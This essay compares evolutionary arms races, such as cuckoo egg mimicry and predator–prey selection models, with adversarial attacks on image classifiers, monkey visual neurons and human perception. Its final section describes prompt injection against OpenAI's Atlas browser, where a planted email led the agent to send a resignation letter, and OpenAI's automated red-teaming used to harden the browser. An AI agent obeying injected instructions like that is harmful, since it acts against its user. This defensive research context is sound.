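Enemies that are individually rare can also pose a common threat if they use the same trick. Gulls, turtles and people all bring worms to the surface, and other birds besides the painted redstart flush insects with their tails. If ten species each made 5% of the attacks on an insect, and all exploited its take-off, the response would help the attacker in half of all attacks. With the figures used for the fish, the insect would do better not to take off. Measuring the risk from only one of these species would therefore make the response look safer than it is.

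Rarity is a weaker explanation for the dunnock's acceptance of cuckoo eggs, because dunnocks meet cuckoos about as often as hosts that reject the eggs do. A dunnock also has much more time to respond than a fish does, because a cuckoo egg lies in the nest for days and the dunnock could examine it repeatedly without putting its own eggs at risk.

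## Unequal stakes: the life-dinner principle

A young cuckoo dies if a dunnock throws out its egg, while a dunnock that keeps the egg loses a brood but may live to breed again. This difference in stakes could help explain why parasites stay ahead of their hosts even where the two meet often.

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs argued that a species under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. They called this the life-dinner principle, after Aesop's fable about a fox and a rabbit (Wiktionary's *life-dinner principle* reproduces the passage). A rabbit that loses the race dies, while a fox that loses goes hungry for a while and can chase another rabbit. A mutation that makes foxes slower may therefore last longer among foxes than a similar mutation would among rabbits, so rabbits should tend to be ahead.

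### Why the principle favours cuckoos

The life-dinner principle favours prey over predators, but it favours parasites such as cuckoos over their hosts. Every cuckoo descends only from cuckoos that fooled a host, while many hosts descend from birds that never met a cuckoo. If warblers make two nests in a lifetime and cuckoos visit 6% of nests, 88% of warblers never find a cuckoo egg.

Comparing two hypothetical inherited changes shows the size of the difference. One makes a host accept one percentage point fewer of the cuckoo eggs it receives, and the other makes a cuckoo's eggs one percentage point more likely to be accepted by hosts. The table shows how much each change would increase the number of the bird's young that are reared. The calculation uses the parasitism and acceptance rates given earlier, and assumes that British warblers in general accept the same proportion of cuckoo eggs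 as those at Wicken Fen.

| Host population | Nests parasitised | Cuckoo eggs accepted | Host's gain | Cuckoo's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed warbler, British average | 6% | 81% | 0.06% | 1.2% |
| Reed warbler, Wicken Fen in 1985 | 22% | 81% | 0.27% | 1.2% |
| Great reed warbler, Hungary | 64% | 67% | 1.1% | 1.5% |

Selection is stronger on the cuckoo in all three cases, though only slightly in Hungary. The hosts would be under stronger selection only if cuckoos destroyed more than half of all broods. The real difference is probably larger than in the table, because the calculation assumes that rejecting a cuckoo egg saves the whole brood.

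Biologists have extended the argument to infections, reasoning that a parasite that meets a resistant host may leave very few offspring, while many hosts escape infection and the rest may lose only a little (Humphreys and Ruxton, *The Dicey Dinner Dilemma*).

Dawkins and Krebs also hoped that thinking in terms of arms races would help explain why hosts detect cuckoo eggs so well and cuckoo chicks so badly. The stakes become more unequal after hatching. The cuckoo's life is at stake at both stages, but a reed warbler can save much of its brood by removing the egg, whereas by the time it could reject the chick, the brood is already lost.

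Unequal stakes don't explain why dunnocks accept cuckoo eggs, however. They can make selection weaker on a host than on its parasite, but a dunnock that rejects cuckoo eggs should still leave more young than one that accepts them, so rejection should still spread. Nor has the parasite evolved faster than its host, because the cuckoos that use dunnocks haven't evolved matching eggs, and neither side seems to have begun an arms race.

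### From one encounter to a lifetime of them

McLean and colleagues accept that losing an encounter is worse for the rabbit than for the fox, but they dispute that selection must therefore be stronger on rabbits. Each chase matters less to the fox, but if there are 200 rabbits for every fox, a fox takes part in 200 times as many chases as a rabbit does.

This is the rare-enemy effect, which works against the life-dinner principle here. Dawkins helped develop both ideas, but McLean and colleagues found no earlier arms-race model that weighed them against each other, so they built one.

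Their first model uses these quantities, all measured over the same unit of time:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *N*x, *N*y | number of prey, number of predators |
| *a* | attacks made by each predator |
| *p* | share of attacks that kill the prey |
| *μ*x | death rate of prey from all other causes |
| *μ*y | death rate of predators from causes other than starvation |
| *b* | how sensitive predators are to starvation |

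The predators make *a* *N*y attacks in total, spread at random over *N*x prey, and a share *p* of these attacks kill. The death rate of prey is therefore *μ*x + *a* *p* *N*y / *N*x. Each predator catches *a* *p* prey, and its death rate in the model is *μ*y + *b* / (*a* *p*). If its catch halves, its risk of starving doubles. A predator in the model can therefore survive a few failures but not a long run of them. Dawkins and Krebs had recognised that foxes that often fail would starve, but thought they might breed first.

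Average lifespan is one divided by the death rate. The model treats lifespan as a measure of fitness, because it holds both populations constant: whenever an animal dies, the offspring of one that is still alive takes its place. The strength of selection is the proportional increase in lifespan as *p* changes in the animal's favour. For prey, which benefit when *p* falls, it is

*S*x = *a* *N*y / (*μ*x *N*x + *a* *p* *N*y).

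For predators, which benefit when *p* rises, it is

*S*y = *b* / (*b* *p* + *μ*y *a* *p*²).

Selection is stronger on the prey when

*b* < (*a* *p*)² × (*N*y / *N*x) × (*μ*y / *μ*x).

A small *b* means that predators seldom starve, so the inequality keeps the central idea of the life-dinner principle. But it also contains six other quantities, any of which can reverse the result.

To see how, set *a* and both death rates from other causes at 1, and *b* at 0.1.

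| Prey per predator | Attacks that kill | Selection on prey | Selection on predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.095 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.010 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.91 | 5.0 |

In the first row, prey live about 0.67% longer if the success rate of attacks on them falls by one percentage point, and predators live about 0.33% longer if their success rate rises by one point. Selection is therefore twice as strong on the prey, as the life-dinner principle predicts. With ten prey per predator, selection is more than three times as strong on the predators as on the prey.

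In the last row, where only one attack in ten succeeds, selection on the predators is over five times as strong as selection on the prey, even though the two are equally common. Frequent failure should therefore push predators to improve, yet biologists have often used the life-dinner principle to explain why predators fail so much.

### Which deaths the contest causes

Multiplied by *p*, the strength of selection on the prey equals the share of prey deaths that these predators cause, and the strength of selection on the predators equals the share of predator deaths that starvation causes. Field workers could measure both shares. If the two species are equally numerous and half of attacks succeed, predators cause 33% of prey deaths and starvation causes 17% of predator deaths. With ten prey per predator, the figures are 5% and 17%. In this model, selection is stronger on whichever species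 has the larger share of its deaths caused by the contest between them.

This explains an odd result that McLean and colleagues report. If predation is the only cause of death for prey, and starvation is the only cause for predators, both shares are 100%, so selection on both prey and predators is exactly 1 / *p*, however sensitive the predators are to hunger.

Humphreys and Ruxton report that Carlsson, Sarnelle and Strayer made a similar verbal argument in 2009, that the balance depends on how much of the prey's mortality the predator causes and how much of the predator's diet the prey makes up. A predator that eats many species can easily do without one of them. The tentacled snake eats only fish, so it may have far more to lose from better-defended fish than the fish have to lose from the snake.

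The rule for comparing deaths depends on how sharply the risk of starvation rises as a predator catches less. If halving its catch made starvation four times as likely instead of twice as likely, selection on predators would be twice as strong for the same share of deaths.

The worked case also overstates how rare predators are at ten prey per predator, because with *a* at 1, a predator makes less than one attack in its life on average. If it instead makes 1,000 attacks per unit of time, half of them successful, and *b* is 100, starvation still causes a sixth of predator deaths. Selection then becomes stronger on predators only above 2,500 prey per predator, compared with 2.5 before. A predator counts as rare here only if its prey are numerous compared with the number it eats. McLean and colleagues are right that the numbers can override the life-dinner principle, but a count of foxes and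 rabbits alone won't show whether they do.

Some evidence suggests that the principle often fails. Studies of food webs find that the traits animals use to find and catch food typically evolve much faster than the traits that make them vulnerable to predators. If prey were generally under stronger selection, we would expect the reverse.

### An arms race with a steady success rate

The first model gives the strength of selection at one moment. McLean and colleagues' second model follows both species as they evolve. Running speeds within each species follow a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. When a predator attacks, the faster animal wins. If the two species have the same average speed, half of attacks succeed.

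A small change in speed matters most when predator and prey are evenly matched. If the prey become faster on average by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary), the predators' success rate falls from 50% to about 47%. If the predators are two standard deviations faster than the prey, they succeed in 92% of attacks, and the same increase in prey speed lowers that rate by only about one percentage point. Prey that are much slower than their predators therefore gain little from getting slightly faster, and how long they live depends mostly on how long they go without meeting a predator.

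The side that is ahead also gains less from further improvement, so its lead need not keep growing. In many of the numerical runs, the two species' speeds eventually increased at the same rate. The predators' success rate then stopped changing, often at an intermediate value, even though both species continued to evolve.

The formulas from the first model roughly predict where the success rate settles, assuming both species respond equally to equal selection. With *b* at 0.1 and *a* and both death rates from other causes at 1, selection is equal when *p* is the square root of a tenth of the number of prey per predator. That gives a success rate of 32% with one prey per predator, 50% with 2.5 and 71% with five. The predators are under stronger selection and catch up if fewer attacks than this succeed, and the prey catch up if more do. With ten or more prey per predator, the predators stay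 under stronger selection until nearly every attack succeeds.

The full model likewise produced cases in which almost every attack killed, but none in which almost every attack failed. Predators that hardly ever catch anything are under intense selection to improve, but prey that nearly always die when attacked may not be if they seldom meet a predator. A defence that fails half the time could therefore be the long-term result of an arms race in which the prey never stopped improving.

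### Why so many attacks fail

Many predators lose most of their encounters with prey. If most predators were rare enough for the numbers to override the life-dinner principle, we would expect them to win most encounters. Humphreys and Ruxton collected examples of predators with low success rates. One species of sea star catches and eats less than 2% of the moving molluscs it targets. A crab spider catches 1.6% of the bumblebees it attacks, and Forster's terns catch a fish on 24% of dives. Lions usually succeed less than half the time after detecting prey.

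Such figures don't show that the prey are winning an arms race. In 1986 the ecologist Peter Abrams pointed out that better defences can make prey more common, so predators meet them more often. If a new defence halves a predator's success rate but the prey become twice as common, the predator may eat as much as before. Abrams also objected to treating failure as a minor loss for the predator, because a predator that fails often enough also dies, though more slowly than captured prey.

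Andrew Sih added in 2005 that hunger can reverse the stakes. A meal may decide whether a starving predator survives, while a prey animal about to die of hunger gains little from escaping.

Humphreys and Ruxton offer another explanation, which they call the dicey dinner. A predator may be able to continue a chase but do better to give up. In their model, prey running from a predator can take a safe path or a risky one, where either animal might be injured. If the prey takes the risky path, the predator must follow or lose it. Following is worthwhile when

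*B*(*C*a + *C*p − *C*a *C*p) > *Q*.

*B* is the value of the meal to the predator, and *Q* is the harm it can expect from the risky path. *C*a is the chance that the path itself kills the prey, and *C*p is the chance that a pursuing predator catches it there. The predator gets the meal either way, so the expression in brackets is the chance that at least one of these happens.

Suppose the prey has a 50% chance of dying on the safe path. On the risky path, the ground kills it 10% of the time, and a pursuing predator catches it 40% of the time if it survives the ground. A predator that follows therefore gets a meal 46% of the time, counting prey killed by the ground. If the risk to the predator is equivalent to losing 60% of a meal, it should give up, and the prey's chance of dying falls from 50% to 10%. If the risk is equivalent to losing only 30% of a meal, the predator should follow, and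 taking the risky path lowers the prey's chance of dying by just four percentage points.

In this account, the prey escapes because both animals are making the best choice available, and neither species has to be lagging behind the other. McLean and colleagues note that the large number of prey per predator strengthens the argument. If each risky chase had a 1% chance of killing a fox, a fox that made 300 of them in a year would have about a 5% chance of surviving, while a rabbit that ran the same risk once or twice would have a 98% to 99% chance.

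The dicey dinner explanation applies only when the prey has time to choose its response. A rabbit in a long chase may have time, but a fish with milliseconds to react to a snake hardly does. Humphreys and Ruxton suggest checking whether predators abandon more attacks where the footing is worse. If they gave up just as often on safe ground, the danger of continuing would not explain their failures well.

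### Dangerous prey and the supply of mutations

Brodie and Brodie argued in 1999 that predators may hardly evolve in response to their prey unless the prey are dangerous, because the stakes are more equal when an attack can kill the predator. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, likewise expect unequal selection to limit continual back-and-forth evolution between many predators and prey, with dangerous prey as an important exception.

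Some newts in western North America contain tetrodotoxin, a powerful nerve poison, and some of the garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance to it. *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution* compared newts and snakes from the same places. It found that the snakes were often far ahead of the newts, but never the reverse. No locality had newts poisonous enough to kill or disable the local snakes. This contradicts the life-dinner principle, which would favour the newts.

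Danger to the snake may be part of the reason, since a snake without enough resistance can die from its meal. But equal stakes alone would not put the snakes ahead. *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution* suggests that genetics helped. A few changes to one protein, a channel that carries sodium into muscle cells, account for much of the snakes' resistance. Each has a large effect, so resistance could evolve quickly. The newts' poison levels, in contrast, vary mainly with how closely related their populations are, which suggests that these levels depend more on the newts' history and movements than on pressure from local snakes. Brockhurst and colleagues suggest that the mismatches could also come from a phase in which poison and resistance are declining.

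Strong selection does not guarantee fast evolution because, as Brodie and Brodie noted, it can use up the inherited variation it acts on. If nearly all rabbits already carry the variants that make them fast, the population would barely change even if being slightly faster were very valuable.

In *Evolutionary Conflict*, Queller and Strassmann (2018) argue that the outcome of a conflict depends partly on how readily each side can evolve and partly on the kinds of power it has. They count good timing and the ability to distort information as forms of power, and the common cuckoo uses both when it lays its eggs. A host may lose to such a parasite even if both are under equally strong selection.

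Generation time affects the outcome too. Other things being equal, an insect with four generations a year needs only a quarter as much selection per generation to keep up with a bird that has one. But McLean and colleagues found that the species with shorter generations was not always ahead. In earlier work on species that help each other, the slower-evolving partner could gain more, which biologists call the Red King effect. In later models of enemy species, faster evolution was always an advantage.

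### What the models leave out

McLean and colleagues' models fix the size of both populations, so better predators never make their prey scarce, as they might in nature. *Evolutionary dynamics of predator—prey systems* notes that a predator that evolved much faster than its prey could wipe out the prey and then die out itself. Dawkins and Krebs thought an arms race could end in extinction. They also suggested that one or both sides might reach an optimum, or that the race might cycle indefinitely.

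The models also assume that predators attack at random. If foxes pick out old or sick rabbits, many of the rabbits they kill would have died soon without leaving more young, and selection for speed would be weaker than we would expect from the number of deaths. The models leave out other predators and prey as well, though a defence against one enemy may work against several. Prey could therefore be well defended against a rare predator because a common predator hunts in the same way.

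The most important omission for explaining why defences stay incomplete is their drawbacks. In the second model, running speed can increase forever without harming the animal. Dawkins and Krebs had considered such drawbacks but assumed that they would not change which side was under stronger selection. Yet these drawbacks could easily decide whether a defence evolves at all. In the worked case with one prey per predator, a defence that lowers the success rate of attacks by one percentage point benefits the prey if it raises their death rate from other causes by less than 1%. With ten prey per predator, the limit is 0.1%. If the defence raised deaths from other causes by 0.5%, it would spread in the first case and disappear in the second.

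Queller and Strassmann describe how birds on the island of Guam lost their defences against predators while there were none to resist, presumably because the defences reduced fitness. People later accidentally introduced the brown tree snake, which wiped the birds out, perhaps because they had lost those defences.

Experiments with bacteria give better evidence that the drawbacks of resistance can halt an arms race. Brockhurst and colleagues describe work on *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it. At first, the bacteria became resistant to more and more viruses, while the viruses became able to infect more and more bacteria. As the drawbacks of resistance built up, the bacteria responded less and less to selection for more of it. After that, neither side's overall ability increased, and different types of bacteria and virus replaced one another in turn. In soil, where nutrients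 are scarce and resistance has greater drawbacks, the escalation never started.

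## Direct comparisons of biological and artificial perception under attack

Cuckoo egg patterns evolve one generation at a time. Computer scientists can search for deceptive inputs much faster, because they can calculate how each part of an image affects an artificial system's answer. Neuroscientists have adapted these methods to monkeys and people, which allows a fairly direct comparison between biological and artificial perception, although most of the image changes are far smaller than the difference between a cuckoo's egg and a dunnock's.

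### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a perceiving system misread it. The system is usually a neural network trained to classify photographs, and the alteration makes it choose the wrong category. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that the alteration need not be invisible. If it had to be invisible, no adversarial example could fool a person, because fooling someone changes what they see.

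Researchers limit the perturbation size, which is how much the attacker may change the image. A computer stores a colour image as three brightness values per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. With a limit of 8/255, no value may change by more than 8 steps. Other experiments limit the total size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1.

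Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 brightness values by either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero. A picture of a cat scores 0.5. An attacker shifts every value by 8/255, or about 0.031, in whichever direction lowers the score. The score falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.96, which takes it below zero and changes the label. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.02.

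The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked inputs. For each training image, the program searches for the allowed change that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the network to classify the altered image correctly. With this search, each training step takes about nine times as much computation, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

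### Attacking neurons in a monkey's brain

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested many researchers' assumption that primate vision was far more robust than any artificial network. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, they studied the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the main pathway that primates use to recognise objects.

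Nobody knows a brain's connections well enough to calculate an attack directly, so the team used an adversarially trained network as a stand-in. They gave it 21 outputs, one for each site where electrodes recorded activity in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, and used it to design small image changes that should raise or lower the activity at each site as much as possible. The monkey then saw the original and altered images for 100 milliseconds each while keeping its eyes still, and the team counted the nerve impulses at each site.

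At the end of each day, the researchers retrained the stand-in model on the monkey's responses and used it to design better attacks for the next day. The attacks became much more effective over six days, and at the smallest perturbation size their effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

To compare the monkey with artificial networks, the team divided the change in each IT site's response by how much that response normally varied between photographs, and did the same for units near the output of several networks. By this measure, the IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained ones.

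The comparison probably understates the monkey's sensitivity, because the team attacked the networks with full knowledge of their connections but attacked the monkey through an imperfect stand-in. To avoid mistaking noise for an effect of the attack, they also counted a change towards the average if it went in the direction that the previous day's stand-in had predicted, and against it otherwise. Guo and colleagues therefore concluded that, unit for unit, adversarially trained networks may already be at least as robust as IT.

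The smallest changes had a total size of 1, less than turning a single black pixel white. In a separate test, 50 people judged whether two images were identical and detected changes of this size 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. At a total size of about 4, changes to a picture from a category that a site normally responded to weakly could make it excite the site as much as pictures from the site's preferred category. At a size of 10, these altered pictures produced an average of 310 impulses per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category.

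These results came from 21 sites in what seems to have been one monkey. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) extended the work to three monkeys in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, and tried to change the activity of chosen sites without disturbing their neighbours. In one experiment, they targeted three sites in turn and used nearly imperceptible image changes to raise their activity by an average of 3.5 to 5.4 times its normal variation. Activity at the neighbouring sites mostly stayed close to its usual level.

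### Why sensitive neurons need not mean a fooled monkey

Neither experiment tested what the monkeys thought they saw. An animal's judgement draws on many neurons, so an attack on one may hardly affect the judgement. If a judgement depended on the average of 1,000 sites, and an attack moved one site by three times its normal variation, the average would move by only 0.003 of that variation. To fool the animal, the attacker would have to push many sites towards the same wrong answer.

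This may be possible. Gaziv and colleagues also shifted the activity of groups of about ten sites towards patterns they had chosen in advance. The intended shift was about two and a half times the size of the unintended one, but ten sites are a very small part of IT.

Guo and colleagues suggest that either primates are easier to fool than they seem, or the brain corrects errors by combining neurons in IT or at a later stage. To find out which, researchers could train monkeys to identify objects by pressing buttons, then show them images designed to mislead as many recorded sites as possible. If the monkeys still chose correctly while those sites responded as if to another object, other neurons would have to be correcting the error.

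Eye movements might also protect an animal, because each glance gives the brain a new image. In the 2025 study, the stand-in predicted that no single fixed pattern would work when added to every image. But the team could still produce the intended activity by showing a sequence of eight views of a scene, each altered separately. Eye movements may therefore help more against a fixed picture than against an attacker who can alter every view.

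Similar sensitivity also does not mean that monkeys and networks perceive objects in the same way. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that adversarially trained networks closely resembled one another but diverged from activity in the monkey visual cortex. However, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports that models of the human brain built from adversarially trained networks respond to small changes in a brain-like way. That study attacked the models, not the people whose brain scans they were based on.

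### Small image changes and human judgements

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether images that fool networks also fool people who see them only briefly. They added a layer to ten networks to blur images roughly as the eye does, then designed image changes to fool all ten at once. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut short further processing, and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

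People made more mistakes with the altered pictures than with the originals or with control pictures in which the researchers turned the added pattern upside down, so the noise alone can't explain the effect. In another condition, where neither answer was correct, people were more likely than chance to choose the one the attack favoured. But typical images from the experiment didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked.

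In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) appear to report on the same brief-viewing experiment, in which errors were 4 to 9 percentage points more common than with the upside-down pattern. They then removed the time limit and used smaller changes. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, altered towards different categories, and were asked, for example, which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

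In a forced choice between pictures with changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the version altered towards the named category 52% of the time. A network that the researchers had not used to design the attack did so 85.3% of the time. The human bias was unlikely to be chance and grew with larger changes, but it remained slight. People made relatively few errors when they had to classify a single altered picture.

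Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects when they showed people images altered to fool adversarially trained networks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and viewers chose among nine kinds of animal. When the changes had a total size of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, viewers chose it 60% of the time. Changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

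| Experiment | Viewing time | Change in brightness values, out of 255 | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63–71 ms | up to 32 | 4–9 percentage points more errors than the control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | unlimited | up to 2 | chose the target 52% of the time (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues, 2023 | 200 ms | typically about 20 | chose the target 60% of the time (chance 11%) |

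The figure of 20 comes from spreading a total change of 30 evenly over the image's 150,528 brightness values. In practice, some values change much more than others.

Whether the third experiment fooled people is debatable. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) sets a strict standard for a human adversarial example, requiring that a small change make people see almost any picture, not just hard or ambiguous ones, as whatever the attacker chooses. The 2023 experiment comes closest to meeting this standard. But Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when the total size of the change is above about 20, an attacker can change people's answers just by pasting in another object. If an altered picture of a dog contains a recognisable bird, someone who answers "bird" has not clearly made a mistake.

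### An illusion that a fly and a network may share

*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) links an adversarial attack to an illusion that works on real animals. The researchers used a network whose connections follow the mapped wiring of a fruit fly's visual system. They added a component to predict whether an approaching object would hit the fly, then searched for surface textures that made it wrongly predict a miss.

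A fly detects motion partly by comparing the light at one point with the light at a neighbouring point a moment later. The adversarial textures worked by reversing the motion signal from this comparison. An illusion called reverse-phi, in which a moving pattern switches between light and dark, reverses the same signal and makes real flies turn the wrong way. When the researchers designed textures only to reverse this signal, without using the network, the network still failed.

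The network correctly judged some equally unfamiliar textures, so unfamiliarity was not the cause. Similar networks without the fly's exact wiring were more robust to almost all the attacks and other disturbances.

Nobody has yet shown these textures to a fly. The modelled cells feed into the escape pathway that painted redstarts exploit, so the obvious test is whether flies are slower to jump away from an approaching object that has one of these textures. If they escape as quickly as usual, they must have some protection that the model lacks.

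### How robust the best image classifiers are

The standard test of robustness uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, with a limit of 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In April 2026, its top entry was a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, though *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) had reported a higher score. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four of the strongest networks, and the table shows the best of them.

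| Network | Images | Allowed change | Correct without attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.8% | 0% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 82.5% | 44.1% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

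Adversarial training greatly improves robustness, but attacks still lower accuracy by about 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on ImageNet. The real gap could be larger, because a better attack may find failures that AutoAttack misses. For example, a tailored attack lowered one CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 75.3% to 73.1%. Only certified defences come with a proof that no allowed change to the input will alter the answer.

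Robust networks also tend to make more mistakes on unaltered pictures, somewhat as a host that readily rejects eggs may lose more of its own. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. Robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar design on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The ten most robust ImageNet networks averaged 77.9% on unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary network reached 91%.

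High scores don't mean that a network sees as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion", for example, and the other "race car". They asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four networks they used agreed with people about half the time, but the design largely guaranteed this, because each person's choice had to match exactly one of the two networks behind the image.

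The results for 17 other robust networks are more informative because those networks were not used to generate the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Images on which two robust networks disagree are probably hard for similar networks too, so the difference may be smaller on ordinary photographs.

### Whether more data and computing power close the gap

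Larger networks and more training help. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best CIFAR-10 score under attack rose from 44% to 71% in six years. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that a giant network trained on a web-scale image collection beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points.

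But each further gain takes a lot of computation. Debenedetti and colleagues found that extra computing power improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. Wu and colleagues raised their score from 71.3% to 75.0% by using a larger network and training it five times as long, which took about 16 times as much computer time, judging by the training speeds they report.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data, and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, regardless of how much data and computing power are used. Approaching that limit would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their own best network took somewhat over 10²¹. The forecast extrapolates far beyond the data and assumes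 that training methods don't improve. Wu and colleagues' gain came partly from a different kind of network, which the formula did not cover.

Part of the remaining gap may come from a flaw in the test. Three members of Bartoldson's team correctly identified, on average, about 64% of the 2,629 altered pictures that fooled their best network. The team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed the original object. Excluding these raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

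If people also recognised every picture that the network got right, they would score about 90% on the whole test, or 96% without the unclear pictures. The pictures were designed to fool the network, so these figures are weak evidence of how people would do under an attack aimed at them. Three raters from the research team are also too few to set a firm human standard.

### From tiny changes to obvious mimics

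In these experiments, the attacker starts with a picture that the network classifies correctly and changes it as little as possible. A dunnock has almost the reverse problem, because it keeps a cuckoo's egg that looks nothing like its own. A network that resisted every tiny change could still make this kind of error. Reznik and colleagues describe "fooling images", which a network confidently assigns to a category although a person can recognise nothing in them. These are a closer parallel to a cuckoo egg in a dunnock's nest, or to a cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest.

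Some of Lindholm's reed warblers kept model eggs that they had clearly noticed were odd, whereas even that parallel assumes that the bird misperceives the egg. The standard tests require a network to choose a category and count every wrong answer equally. A host's response also depends on what it could lose by rejecting an egg, so it doesn't measure perception alone.

The African cuckoo's close copies of drongo eggs are more like small perturbations. But the cuckoo is a much weaker attacker in one respect, because a female can't change her egg's appearance to match the clutch she finds. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, designed a separate change for every picture and every recording site, and learned from the monkey's responses each day. However, natural deceivers aren't limited to small changes.

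The monkey experiments show that a brain can have exploitable weaknesses that were never part of an arms race. No predator or parasite could produce those pixel patterns, so monkeys have had no reason to evolve a defence. Their sensitivity therefore doesn't help us decide whether a host that has lived with cuckoos for thousands of generations is in evolutionary lag or at equilibrium.

Researchers could make a closer comparison by attacking a host's egg recognition directly, putting painted eggs in reed warbler nests and using the birds' responses to choose the next patterns. The aim would be to find eggs that warblers accept even though they look very different from the warblers' own. If warblers accepted some patterns much more often than real cuckoo eggs, they would have weaknesses that cuckoos have not yet exploited. If a long search found no such patterns, it would suggest that warblers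 reliably notice large differences, and that those that keep an odd egg have usually noticed that it is odd.

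## Does deception in nature show that artificial systems cannot be fully robust?

Cuckoos still fool reed warblers after thousands of generations, and small image changes still fool the best classifiers. It is tempting to infer that no perceiving system can be fully robust. The argument would go like this:

1. Parasites and predators have exploited animals' senses for thousands or millions of generations.
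2. Many animals are still easy to deceive.
3. If full robustness were possible, natural selection would have produced it by now.
4. Whatever prevents full robustness in animals also prevents it in artificial systems.
5. Therefore, no artificial system can be fully robust.

There is good evidence that the deception is old and still works. The claim about natural selection is much weaker. Selection favours accurate perception only as far as it helps animals leave more descendants. Some of Lindholm's reed warblers, for example, kept eggs they had clearly noticed were odd.

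Selection also has no foresight. It can't favour a useless variant for being the first step towards a good defence, and it can't prepare a host for a parasite that hasn't arrived yet. Engineers can do both, so the failure of selection to produce a perfect defence is weak evidence that nobody could build one.

Whether the obstacles to full robustness in nature also apply to software depends on the obstacle. Apart from a published comparison between immune cells and neural networks, the parallels below are inferences from the biology, not experimental results.

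### Lag and retraining

Prompt injection is an attack on systems built around a language model, a program that generates text. The attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and the system follows them as if they came from the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company looks for such attacks on Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can read pages and act for the user.

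OpenAI trained a second language model to attack its Atlas browser by trial and error. This model can test an attack in a simulator, see how the browser would respond, and revise the attack before using it. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the browser to send the user's boss a resignation letter. OpenAI trained the browser's model against the new attacks and gave the improved version to all Atlas users.

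In the model of egg rejection, a useful variant could take hundreds of generations to spread. A software update can reach every user within days, and it can cover attacks that no outsider has yet tried. The slow spread of defences in nature is therefore a poor reason to expect artificial defences to stay incomplete.

A missing genetic variant is a closer parallel, because designers can train only against attacks that they or their tools have found. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how defences have repeatedly failed. Training networks against a simple one-step attack stopped that attack but not later ones that used several steps. Other researchers then broke a group of defences presented at a 2018 conference.

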